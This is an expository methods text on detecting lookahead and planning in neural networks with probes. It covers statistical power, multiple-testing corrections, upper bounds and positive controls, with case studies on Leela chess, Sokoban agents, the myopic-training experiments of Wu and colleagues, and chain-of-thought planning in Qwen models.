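Requiring Leela to be correct also excludes some real cases of look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's middle layers favour the winning move but its final output is a different move. Probes still identified the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Jenner and colleagues' filter was sensible, because one can't normally know which line a network followed to a wrong answer.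 But anyone trying to show that a network does not look ahead should include some of its mistakes and report them separately.

Experimenters can also select inputs by how much search a conventional program needs to solve them, without using the network's own answers. Razlighi and colleagues ran the chess engine Stockfish on their 10,000 test puzzles. It found the answer at its shallowest setting in 7,748 of them, although even that setting follows sequences of captures. Only 462 puzzles needed a search depth of six or more. An experimenter studying long horizons would do better to collect more puzzles like these than to test on the whole set.

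### Codes spread over several positions or layers

Probing every layer separately can still miss a variable. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. An ideal observer of such a sequence would track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities, called the belief state, determine the best predictions for the whole future.

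One process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that records whether they differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. A linear regression on the transformer's final layer could not recover the belief states, but a regression on all the layers joined together could. Distances between belief states in this joint representation closely matched the true distances, with an R² of 0.95. Shai and colleagues explain that a network can discard a distinction before its output if the distinction doesn't affect the next token. A probe of only the last layer would then miss such information about the more distant future.

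*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this work to ordinary language models, prompted with long sequences from 40 such processes. It applies linear probes to every layer, but only at positions after the first 15,000 tokens, when the models' predictions had stabilized. The belief states were easier to decode than next-token predictions alone would explain, and the size of the difference varied across processes in line with the theory. For one process the theoretical difference is zero, because each belief state is a linear function of the next-token prediction. Testing only that process would have revealed no extra information about the future, whatever the network represented.

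Codes can spread over positions in the same way. In the simplified Othello example, a disc's colour depended on the product of two numbers. If those numbers were at different tokens, a probe on either token alone would score 50%, and only a non-linear probe that read both could recover the colour.

A simpler possibility is that twenty positions each carry a weak part of the signal. If the parts are equally strong and their noise is independent, and a probe on all twenty positions can reach 77% accuracy, a probe on any one of them can reach only about 57%.

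Joint probes can find such codes, but they need much more training data. Leela's whole board has 64 × 768 = 49,152 activations per layer. If a linear probe on all of them could reach 69% with unlimited data, it would reach only about 55% with the 15,750 puzzles in the Leela training set, according to the mean-difference formula. It would need about 730,000 puzzles to come within 2 points of 69%, while a probe that read a single square containing the whole signal would need about 11,000.

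Some designs need fewer weights. The Leela probe uses the same matrices for every square and has about 49,000 weights, whereas an ordinary linear probe from the whole board to 64 possible landing squares would have about 3.1 million. Another method compresses each position's activations to a few dozen numbers before joining them, but this may discard the signal. A third trains a probe at each position and then combines their outputs. This works for faint signals that add up, but not for a product of two numbers held at different positions, because neither probe can predict the product from its own position.

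### Correcting for many tests

A wide search produces false positives. Probing 64 layers at 20 positions for 10 horizons takes 12,800 tests, and if there were no signal anywhere, about 640 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this on a BERT model with random weights, by correlating components of its activations at each layer with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some correlations pass the 5% threshold, but according to the paper, probably none would survive a correction for the number of tests.

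The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 12,800 tests, a score has to lie 4.47 standard errors above chance instead of 1.645. The minimum detectable effect with 500 test items becomes

(4.47 + 0.842) × 0.5/√500 ≈ 12 points,

up from 5.6. Getting back to 5.6 points would take about 2,300 items, which is a moderate price for a search of this size.

The correction assumes the worst about how the tests are related. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their probes tend to be right and wrong on the same items, and 12,800 tests offer fewer than 12,800 separate chances of a lucky score. A permutation test on the maximum score takes this into account:

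1. Train a probe at every site for every horizon, and record the highest score in the whole search.
2. Shuffle the labels among episodes, moving each episode's whole future together and using the same shuffle at every site.
3. Train all the probes again on the shuffled labels and record the highest score.
4. Repeat the shuffling and retraining about 1,000 times. The value that only 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed is the threshold for every site.

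If chance scores differ between horizons, the experimenter should first convert each score to a number of standard errors above chance.

Brain researchers have long used this method. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* describes it for images with many measured points. *Valid population inference for information-based imaging* (2015) applies it to the accuracies of classifiers trained at many places in the brain, which closely resemble the results of a probe sweep. It warns that a small test set allows only a few possible accuracies, so many shuffles tie with the real result and inflate the p-value. A graded score such as the average loss avoids most ties.

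The gain in sensitivity depends on how strongly the tests are correlated. If 12,800 tests behaved like 500 independent tests, the minimum detectable effect with 500 items would fall from 12 points to about 10.

The main obstacle is computing time, because repeating this search for 1,000 shuffles of the labels means training 12.8 million probes. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses a shortcut for ridge regression, whose predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. The matrix is computed once for each layer and split of the data, and each shuffle then takes a single multiplication. *Excess Separability* estimates that 1,000 shuffles would take seconds on a laptop for 24 layers and 1,000 examples in each of two classes. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression.

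### Selecting a site and testing it on new data

Many experimenters avoid the correction by choosing the best site on one set of data and testing it on another, which must not overlap the first. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls using the same data for selection and testing circular analysis, or "double dipping". In a search of 12,800 independent sites with no signal, the best score on 500 items would typically be about 58.7%, but the same site would typically score near chance on new data.

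Razlighi and colleagues chose the layer, the stage of image generation and the regularisation strength on 1,834 validation puzzles, then evaluated only the chosen probe, once, on the test puzzles. This is the better procedure, and it makes their positive result easy to interpret.

This procedure has a weakness when used to support a negative claim, because the final test bounds the advantage only at the chosen site, and a different site may have the signal. If one of 12,800 sites had a true accuracy of 55% and the rest had no signal, choosing the site that scored highest on 500 validation items would find the right one only about one time in twenty, because some other site would usually score higher by luck. With 5,000 items, it would almost always find the right one.

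*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) describes a way to use the same data to pick the best-scoring site and to estimate its score. The method widens the interval around the best score to allow for the selection, but corrects only for the sites that could plausibly have come first. When one site is far ahead, the interval is much narrower than it would be if the method corrected for every site. In a null result, thousands of sites have similar scores, so the method has to correct for most of them and the interval is only slightly narrower.

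### One upper bound for the whole search

Corrections such as Bonferroni's protect against false positives, and in a search for absence they can make the claim too easy. Adding a thousand sites where nobody expects a signal raises the threshold for significance everywhere, and so makes a null result more likely. An upper bound avoids this:

U = max over s in S of [A(s) − B + 1.645 × SE(s)].

A(s) is again the probe's score and B its baseline's, here for the same horizon, and SE(s) is the standard error of their difference. Each term is the ordinary one-sided 95% upper limit for one site. U is the largest of these limits, so adding a site can raise U but not lower it.

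U needs no correction for the number of tests. If the true advantage at some site is 2 points or more, U can fall below 2 points only if the limit at that site does, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other sites can only make a false claim of absence less likely. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014) explains this method, which statisticians call an intersection-union test. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) applies the same reasoning to clinical trials, using the smallest of the ordinary lower limits to support a claim that a treatment helps under every planned analysis.

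The same paper notes that such a bound can be too cautious when several effects are nearly equal, as they are in a search that finds nothing. If there were no signal, the highest-scoring of 12,800 independent sites would typically be about 3.9 standard errors above chance, so U would be about 12 points with 500 test items. Bringing U below 2 points 80% of the time would take about 21,000 items, compared with 3,900 for a single site. Correlation between sites would reduce the 21,000.

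Researchers can also use less data by leaving out sites they have good reason to think are unlikely to hold a plan. Jenner and colleagues expected Leela to represent future moves on the squares those moves involve, because its output for each move depends only on the activations of the starting and landing squares. Their probe compares all 64 squares at once, so a search at one horizon needs only 15 tests, one per layer. A bound of 2 points would then take about 9,100 items, but it would not cover a plan that Leela stored in some other form.

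## Positive controls: testing the probe where lookahead is known to exist

An upper bound shows how little a probe found, but not whether the probe would have found a plan if the network had one. If an experimenter accidentally pairs each game's activations with another game's labels, every probe will score near its baseline, and a large test set will give that useless result a tight bound. A positive control, a case in which the signal is certainly present, can expose such a mistake. If the same procedure fails there too, its failure on the original question is hardly evidence of anything, as happened with Sion's first result on Gemma.

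### Four kinds of control

The easiest control is to probe the same activations for another variable. An experimenter who probes a chess network for its move two turns ahead can also probe for the piece on each square, or for the move the network is about to play. Like success on a control task, success here makes it unlikely that broken training explains a failure to find the later move. It doesn't show that the probe could find a variable that the network represents more weakly or in another form.

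A stricter control uses the same variable at a later point, when it must be present. Suppose a probe is trained to predict a move five turns in advance. When the network is about to play that move, its final activations must determine it. The experimenter trains the same kind of probe on those later activations, with the same labels and number of examples. If this probe fails, the probe family, the site or the training is inadequate. Repeating the test at each turn in between also shows where the signal fades. The control's weakness is that a move about to be played is usually a stronger signal than a plan, and the network may keep the two in different layers.

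Experimenters can also run the whole procedure on a network known to look ahead, such as Leela. This tests the search as well as the probe, provided they don't use what others have learned about where the plan is. But a procedure that works on one network may fail on another that stores its plans differently.

Finally, an experimenter can plant a signal of known strength in the activations and weaken it until the probe no longer detects it. This measures the procedure's detection limit, the weakest signal it detects reliably, whereas the other controls give only a pass or a fail.

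### A precedent from brain scanning

In one neuroscience study, a classifier passed an easy control but still failed to detect its target. A brain scanner records the activity of small blocks of tissue, called voxels, and researchers train classifiers to predict from the pattern of voxels what a person or animal is looking at. *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI* (Dubois, de Berker and Tsao, 2015) compared such classifiers with recordings from single neurons in several patches of the macaque brain that respond to faces.

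From the scans, the classifiers could decode the direction a face was pointing in every patch, and the neurons in those patches also encoded it. The classifiers could not decode whose face it was, although neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain represented identity very strongly. In one patch, the neurons encoded both identity and direction, but the classifiers could decode only direction.

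Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to weak clustering, meaning that neurons with similar responses to identity are not close together. Suppose a voxel contains 100,000 neurons, and each fires more for one of two faces by the same amount. If they all prefer the same face, the voxel's average activity differs between the faces by that amount. If their preferences are randomly mixed, they nearly cancel, and the difference is typically about 0.3% of that amount.

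An experimenter with only the scans could have used viewpoint as a positive control, decoded it successfully, and wrongly concluded that these patches don't represent identity. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports decoding identity from scans of a human face region, so the failure doesn't apply to all scanning.

Probes on artificial networks read each activation separately, so they avoid this problem unless the experimenter averages or compresses the activations first. They can still miss a variable because of how the network encodes it. A good control variable therefore has to be encoded in a similar way to the variable being tested for, and about as strongly.

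### A transformer that has to compute in advance

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, built a task that a small transformer can do well only by preparing for later positions. At each position n, the transformer receives a random number xₙ, drawn from a bell curve, and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ.

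When the switch is 0, the answer is the current number. When it is 1, the answer is the sum of ten sines, one for each of the ten previous numbers. The transformer has only two layers, and computing ten sines at once in the second is hard. It is far easier for each position to compute the sine of its own number when that number arrives, and for later positions to add up the stored results. The value sin(10xₙ) is useless at position n itself, because yₙ never depends on it.

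Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these sines from the transformer's 128 activations at each position. A linear probe can't compute the sine from the raw input x, because sin(10x) rises and falls so many times over the usual range of x that its correlation with x is below 10⁻²⁰.

At the input, the activations correlated only with xₙ. After the first layer, a linear probe could recover sin(10xₙ), but not the sines of earlier numbers. After the second layer, it could recover those too. This order is expected if each position computes its own sine and later positions collect the results. The probes were scored on the same examples used to fit them, which usually inflates the scores, but with 128 weights and at least 50,000 examples the inflation is under half a percentage point.

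The transformer computes these values even when later positions rarely use them. When p is 0.01, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use a given sine.

Wu and colleagues compare two ways of training the same network. Ordinary training adjusts the computation at position n to reduce the error there and at every later position that uses its activations. In what they call myopic training, the gradient (the signal used to adjust the network's weights) from errors at later positions does not reach earlier activations, so training does not reward computing anything for later use. With p at 0.3, the ordinary transformer had a loss of 0.003 and the myopic one had a loss of 1.03. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

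The two networks make good controls because they share an architecture and training data. A probe for advance computation should succeed on the ordinary network and fail on the myopic one. Wu and colleagues report linear-probe scores for the ordinary networks and correlations with individual activations for the myopic one. An experimenter reusing them should run the full probe on both networks and on an untrained copy, because random non-linear layers might already make part of the sine readable.

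This control also tests for something narrower than what most claims about lookahead cover. The sine is a fact about the present input that the network stores for later. A probe that finds the sine can detect stored intermediate results but might still miss a planned move or a word chosen in advance.

The same paper compared the two kinds of training on ordinary text, using a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained from scratch on 4.6 million passages of at most 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of the earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 computes little specifically to help predict later words. Most of the features that help with later words are what they call breadcrumbs, which the model computes to predict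 the next word and which remain useful afterward.

That finding dates from 2024 and comes from models that were small even then. In the same experiments, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size across the Pythia language models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so there is no reason to expect the GPT-2 result to hold for much larger models.

### A Sokoban agent that plans

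Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the rules and no search program. The agent solved 97.3% of new levels. The paper is useful here because it reports both a strong positive result and a negative one from the same activations.

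The agent has three layers, which it runs three times before each move. Each layer has a memory, called the cell state, that holds 32 numbers for each of the board's 64 squares. Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent plans square by square. For each square, they trained a linear probe to predict the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". With 32 inputs and five possible answers, the probe has 160 weights, and it uses the same weights on every square.

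The table gives the F1 score for each direction. The baseline is the same kind of probe on the raw input.

| Direction of the push | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Left | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Right | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.31 |

This baseline is very weak because its only input is what is on the one square. When both probes were given a patch of nine squares, the baseline rose to between 0.40 and 0.42, and the probe on the agent's cell state reached 0.92 to 0.94. Similar probes, given a single square, predicted the direction from which the agent itself would next step onto that square, with F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.84.

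The evidence that the agent uses these representations comes from interventions. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then added the probe's weight vectors to the cell state, marking the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with its direction. Intervening at the third layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The decoded plans also became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, which gave it more time to compute. Together, these results make the agent a good example of a network that looks ahead.

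### The negative result from the same agent

Bush and colleagues then tested another possibility, that the agent plans by holding an ordered list of actions, such as left, left, up, right. If so, its cell state should contain the action for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. They trained linear probes on a whole layer at once to predict the action at each horizon from 1 to 10 steps. A layer has 64 × 32 = 2,048 numbers, so with five possible actions each probe has 10,240 weights.

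These probes perform only slightly better than probes on the raw input. Bush and colleagues conclude that this falsifies the hypothesis that the agent plans by forming a sequence of actions. They think the small advantage arises because the probes can decode some information about future actions from the square-by-square plan.

The test set was large enough to detect small effects. With 25,700 positions from 1,000 episodes, the minimum detectable effect for a score near 50% is about 0.8 percentage points if the positions are independent. If positions in the same episode were similar enough to multiply the variance by eight, the minimum would rise to about 2.2 points.

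The training data is more of a concern. Both kinds of probe used the same 106,600 training positions, but the small probe gets a label for every square, about 6.8 million in total and more than 42,000 per weight. The large probe gets one label per position, or about 10 per weight. The baseline on the raw input has only 2,240 weights and about 48 labels per weight, so overfitting would hurt the probe on the agent more than the baseline it has to beat.

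The mean-difference formula gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a probe loses when training data is limited. If the best possible linear probe could tell two actions apart 69% of the time from a given signal, a probe with 2,048 inputs trained on 106,600 independent examples would reach 68.5%. If the positions within an episode were so alike that each of the 3,000 training episodes counted as one example, it would reach only 60%. The true figure lies somewhere between, so a shortage of data may have weakened the result, but it probably isn't the whole explanation.

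The form of the probe matters more. Suppose the cell state holds a complete plan as an arrow on every square, and separately records the agent's position. The next action is the arrow on the agent's square, so a probe has to use the position to select one arrow, but a linear probe can only add up contributions from all the squares. In a simplified version, each of 64 squares has an arrow pointing left or right at random, and the agent is equally likely to be on any of them. A weighted sum of the arrows can do no better than follow the majority, which is right about 55% of the time, while looking up the arrow on the agent's square is always right.

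We should therefore expect these probes to beat the baseline only slightly, even if the agent had planned every move. Bush and colleagues make the related point that the probes can't simply read actions off the plan, because it is usually unclear which planned path the agent will follow. A fairer test would give the probe the nine squares around the agent, wherever it stands. That probe would have 1,440 weights and about 74 examples per weight.

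The one-step result can serve as an internal check, because it comes close to testing the same variable at a point where it must be present. Bush and colleagues describe the margin as small for horizons of one to ten steps as a group, and do not say whether "one step" is the action the agent is about to take or the one after it. If it is the action about to be taken, a small margin at one step would mean that the probe missed an action the agent had already computed, and its failure at five or ten steps would then be very weak evidence against lookahead. If the probe did well at one step and badly afterwards, the negative result would be much more convincing.

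The probe could fail this check because it read the wrong activations rather than because it was too weak. Each layer has an output state as well as a cell state, and the part of the network that chooses the action reads the last layer's output state. The next action could therefore be easy to decode from the output state but hard to decode from the cell state.

The successful square-by-square probes are the easiest kind of positive control. They show that the recorded activations and the labels were sound and that the agent does look ahead, but not that a linear probe on the whole board could have found a list of actions, because the square-by-square probes have a different form and far more training data. If Bush and colleagues had tried only the whole-board probes, they could easily have concluded that this agent doesn't plan.

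### Other evidence about this kind of network

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own agent with the same architecture and probed both of its states. Their probe for the direction of box pushes had an F1 score of 0.86 and predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

They also trained probes to predict the agent's next action from the activations of any single square. The F1 scores were 0.92 for down, 0.85 for left and 0.92 for right. The combined prediction from all the squares matched the agent's choice 77.9% of the time on levels of medium difficulty. In that agent, the next action is easy to read from almost any square. If it was hard to read in the agent that Bush and colleagues studied, a likely reason is that they probed the cell state.

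Whole-board linear probes can also work very well on this architecture. One that predicted the agent's estimate of its future reward explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variance. This supports the general method, but it is an easy control. A probe on activations averaged over the whole board did nearly as well, and Taufeeque and colleagues think that both probes mostly count the squares the agent will step on. A weighted sum is good at counting, but finding the next action in a plan of arrows requires a lookup.

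The same paper contains a less convincing negative result. The agent sometimes paces, walking in a circle without touching a box, which gives it time to improve its plan. A probe for whether the agent was currently pacing had an F1 score of 0.31, and Taufeeque and colleagues take this to suggest that the network doesn't represent pacing. But always answering "yes" would score only 0.128, less than half as much, so this is a weak positive result. The probe's data also left out the first five steps of every episode, which is when most pacing begins on levels of medium difficulty.

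In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels in the output states of the agent's three layers. Each channel holds one number per square of the board. They found 20 channels that mark where boxes will move in a particular direction and 10 that do the same for the agent. Another eight hold the agent's next action, four at the agent's own square and four across the whole board. Each of these eight predicts the next action with an AUROC near 100%, but none predicts later actions well.

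This supports what Bush and colleagues concluded about the form of the plan. The agent seems to store its route as marks on the board and to convert them into an action only when it is about to move. The support comes mainly from finding the mechanism rather than from the failure of the whole-board probes. However, the plan contains some information about order, because separate channels hold short-term and long-term moves. When two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first is over. The researchers also could not recognise a pattern in 21 of the 96 channels.

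### Planting a signal

None of these Sokoban studies, nor the one by Wu and colleagues, reports a detection limit. Bush and colleagues came closest, in an experiment with another purpose. They multiplied the vectors that steer the agent by a range of strengths and recorded how often it took the longer route. Weak vectors had little effect, and very strong ones also failed, probably because they pushed the activations far outside their normal range. To find the detection limit of a probe, an experimenter would vary the strength in the same way but record whether the probe finds the signal. For a variable with two values, the procedure could be as follows:

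1. Shuffle the labels among episodes, so that they no longer match anything the network represents. Write each label as y = +1 or −1.
2. Choose a direction v, which is a list of numbers with length 1 and one entry for each activation.
3. Replace each list of activations h with h + (Δσ/2) · y · v, where σ is the standard deviation of the activations along v. The averages of the two classes are now Δ standard deviations apart in that direction.
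4. Run the complete procedure on the altered activations, including the search over layers and the choice of penalty, and record whether it reports a signal.
5. Repeat this at least 50 times for each strength, with new shuffles and new directions. Include a strength of zero, at which the procedure should report a signal only about 5% of the time.
6. Report the smallest Δ that the procedure finds in 80% of the runs.

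With 50 runs, a detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 6 points, so experimenters should use more runs near the limit. A variable with several values needs a separate vector for each value.

The table shows rough predictions from the mean-difference formula, assuming one site with 2,048 activations, 10,000 independent training examples and 2,000 independent test items.

| Planted strength Δ | Accuracy of the best linear probe | Expected accuracy of the trained probe | Chance of detection |
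|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 50.9% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 56.0% | 51.9% | 52% |
| 0.4 | 57.9% | 53.2% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 54.8% | Over 99% |

The detection limit is a planted signal with a strength of about 0.37, from which the best linear probe would reach 57% accuracy. Calculated from the size of the test set alone, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 percentage points, which makes the experiment look more sensitive than it is. The planted signals give a higher limit because the probe must also learn them during training. With a Bonferroni correction for 12,800 tests, the limit would rise to a signal that allows about 61% accuracy.

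### Why planted signals are easier to find

A planted signal is simpler than most natural ones because the experimenter adds the same vector for a given label on every input, at a known place. A network's own representation of a future move may appear on only a few inputs, be spread over several positions, or reverse sign depending on whose turn it is. A linear probe could detect very weak planted vectors and still miss a signal whose sign reverses.

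The label of a planted signal is also exact. With a real future-state variable, the experimenter labels each position with what eventually happened, but the network may have planned something else and later changed its plan. Because the planted signal is independent of the raw input, the baseline can't account for any of it, whereas it can often account for part of a natural signal.

A signal planted in a random direction can be easier to detect than its nominal strength suggests. Suppose half of the directions in a layer have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half 0.1. A signal of length 1 planted in a random direction lies partly in both halves, and measured along that direction, it separates the two classes by 1.4 standard deviations. But a well-trained linear probe can ignore the noisy half and use the quiet one, where the separation is about 7, or five times as large. The probe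 could not do this with a natural signal that lies only in the noisy half. Experimenters should therefore plant signals in the directions where the activations vary most, as well as in random ones, and report the detection limits separately.

Researchers can also make the planted signal harder to detect by adding it to only a tenth of the inputs, dividing it among several positions, or reversing its sign according to another variable that the network represents. If one of these changes makes the detection limit much worse, the null result is weak evidence against signals of that form.

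Weakening a real signal avoids some of the guesswork. In the Sokoban agent, an experimenter could calculate the average cell state for squares with each label, m_y, and the average for all squares, m. Replacing h with

h − (1 − f)(m_y − m)

keeps a fraction f of the difference between the labels. At f = 1 the activations are unchanged, and at f = 0 the averages are equal and a linear probe has nothing left to use. The values in between give a signal in the directions that a planning network really uses, at whatever strength the experimenter chooses. A probe with a hidden layer may still succeed at f = 0, because equal averages don't remove a non-linear code, so this version gives a detection limit only for linear probes.

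## Negative results about planning in chains of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem, before it gives its answer. If the model has already settled on the answer when it writes the first word, the written reasoning is a poor guide to how it decided. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, used probes to look for answers and plans in a model's activations during the chain, and concluded that models plan only a short way ahead. (This is not the Xu who defined usable information.)

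### Two titles for one claim

The preprint appeared in February 2026, and the researchers presented the work at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, under the title *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026). The claim hardly changed, since the preprint's abstract already limited it to "precise" global planning and both versions describe the models' horizon as "myopic". In both, the researchers also accept that early activations can carry a rough signal of the answer, which they call a "vague gist" in the preprint and a "pattern-matching gist" in the conference slides. The new title is better because the original denied more than the experiments could test.

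In the slides, Xu and colleagues state more openly their assumption that if a model had a precise plan early on, probes for their chosen targets should in principle be able to measure it. Most doubts about the negative conclusion concern this assumption.

### The probe, the models and the tasks

The probe reads the activations h at one token and one layer, and computes

prediction = softmax(GeLU(hA) B L).

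The matrix A compresses h to 256 numbers, GeLU is a smooth non-linear function, and B expands the result to the original width. L is the model's output matrix, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Only A and B are trained. The probe therefore has one hidden layer of 256 units and can compute products that a linear probe can't.

Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each of three targets:

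- the model's final answer, which is always one of 20 tokens
- each of the next eight tokens, with an extra input that tells the probe how far ahead to predict
- the total length of the chain, for which a regression layer replaces L

The researchers studied two models. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model with 64 layers that can answer with or without a chain of thought. The other, which they call the in-domain model, is the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on the study's tasks. Its chains of thought average about 1,300 characters, compared with 10,600 for Qwen3-32B. The researchers expected the in-domain model's steadier reasoning to give an upper bound on planning for these tasks, but it seems doubtful as a general bound because a larger model might plan further.

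Of the twelve tasks, three need explicit step-by-step work, five involve mathematics or logic, and four mainly test knowledge or reading. Each task has up to 4,000 problems for training, 100 for deciding when to stop training and 500 for testing.

### The parity result

The clearest negative result comes from Parity, a task in which the model must determine whether a chosen digit appears an even or odd number of times in a string. The model goes through the string digit by digit and keeps a count. The table shows the average probability that the probe assigned to the model's eventual answer; guessing would give 0.50.

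| Point in the chain | In-domain model | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the fourth-last digit | 0.49 | – |
| After the third-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After the second-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| After the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Best point after the count is complete | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The jump at the last digit is the stricter kind of positive control, because the same probe finds the same variable at a point where it should be present. The current count gives the answer only once the counting is over, so a probe that couldn't tell the last digit from earlier ones would have learned to stay near 50% everywhere. The probe must therefore be combining the count with some sign that the string has ended.

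Before the last digit, the count may say almost nothing about the answer. If each remaining digit is the chosen one with probability q, the current parity matches the final parity k digits later with probability

(1 + (1 − 2q)^k)/2.

If the digits are uniformly random, the chance q that a digit is the chosen one is 10%, and with one digit to go the current count would predict the answer 90% of the time. A probe score of 0.51 would then have suggested that the probe was broken. But in two problems that Xu and colleagues print, the chosen digit makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14. If those are typical, q is near 50% and the current count is useless for predicting the answer. The probe could then beat guessing only if the model had already taken the remaining digits into account.

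The models' direct answers support the null result without any probe. When Qwen3-32B had to answer without a chain, it scored 46.8% on Parity and 45.4% on Cycle, a path-finding task, where guessing gives 50%. With a chain, it scored 80.9% and 96.6%. If the answer had been present at the start in any layer or form that the model could use, the model should have scored higher without a chain. However, the smaller Qwen3-8B also scored exactly 45.4% on Cycle, so both models may have given the same reply every time. The probability they assigned to each reply might be more informative than their accuracy. For the in-domain model, the direct-answer comparison comes from a separately trained network, so it is weaker evidence about the network under study.

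The direct-answering results make the null result at the start of the chain unsurprising. The null result with one digit left is more interesting, because the model would only have to combine its current count with one digit from the prompt. A transformer can do this easily, but the probe finds no sign that either model does it in advance. An experimenter could check this without a probe by cutting the chain off after the second-to-last digit and making the model answer immediately.

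Cycle would allow another test of the same kind. Half of its graphs are a single loop of n arrows, for which the answer is yes. The other half are two loops of n/2 arrows, with the start and target in different loops, for which the answer is no. The model follows the arrows from the start. Once it has taken more than n/2 steps without returning to the start, there can be only one loop, so the answer must be yes. In about half of the yes problems, this happens before the model reaches the target. Xu and colleagues report that the answer becomes readable only after the model has traced a complete path or loop. Scoring the probe just after n/2 steps would show whether the in-domain model, which trained on such graphs, had learned to infer the answer early.

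### Planning a route without knowing the answer

A null result from probing for the final answer is evidence that the model hasn't computed the answer in advance, but it is hardly evidence that the model has no plan for computing it. A model could have a complete plan for Parity (go through the digits, keep a count, report whether it is even) while its activations contain no information about the answer, just as someone about to add up a long column of figures knows the method but not the total.

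The other two targets come closer to the route, but neither measures it well. Across tasks, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then fell. It fell much less on Parity and Cycle, whose chains follow a fixed pattern. Xu and colleagues count this as some longer-range planning, but a probe could also continue the pattern from the text so far, and they report no text-only baseline. In ordinary prose, by contrast, a probe for exact tokens would miss a plan to rule out option B next, because the model could word that step in dozens of ways. Eight tokens is also a short horizon, since a single step in Cycle, such as "v_815 -> v_402", probably takes up most of it.

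The results on chain length have a similar problem. The probe predicted length well on Parity and Subsum, a task about sums of non-adjacent numbers, and poorly on most other tasks. Xu and colleagues discount these two successes because longer inputs produce longer chains, so the probe could be detecting input length. That is reasonable, though a probe trained on input length alone would have settled the question. On Cycle, chain length depends on how far away the target is. A model that plans to follow the arrows until it reaches the target can't know that distance without doing the search, so the probe's failure on Cycle isn't evidence that the model lacks a plan.

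Better targets for probing would be choices the model could make before doing the work, such as which method to use, which option to examine first or which quantity to calculate next. Experimenters would need problems on which the model does not always make the same choice, because otherwise a probe could predict the choice from the question alone.

### Early answers on knowledge questions

On questions that depend mostly on knowledge, the same probe often finds the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore let each model write five tokens, then stopped the chain and had the model answer directly if the probe was already confident. At one threshold, the in-domain model skipped its chain on 40.2% of the questions in CSQA, a test of common sense, and on 30.4% of those in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It skipped no chains on Parity. Average accuracy over all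 twelve tasks fell by 0.47 points.

They nevertheless deny that these early signals come from a precise plan. Their main reason is that on almost every task, the best early probe score was lower than the model's accuracy when it answered directly.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks. A model that answers directly can use every layer and every token of the prompt, and it has to produce the answer next. The probe gets only one list of activations, taken when the model is about to write something like "Okay, let's see". The low score may mean that the model hasn't worked out the answer, or that the answer is at another token or in a form the probe can't read. In nine of the tasks, the probe also has to predict the letter of an answer option. In a word problem about roof shingles, a model might already have arrived at 100 cases without having matched 100 to option D.

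Running the same probe while the model answers directly would help to decide between these explanations:

1. Ask the model the same questions without a chain, and record its activations from the end of the question up to the answer.
2. Train the same 256-unit probe on them, with the same number of problems, at every layer.
3. Compare the probe's score with the model's own direct accuracy, which for Qwen3-32B is 78.8% on MMLU.

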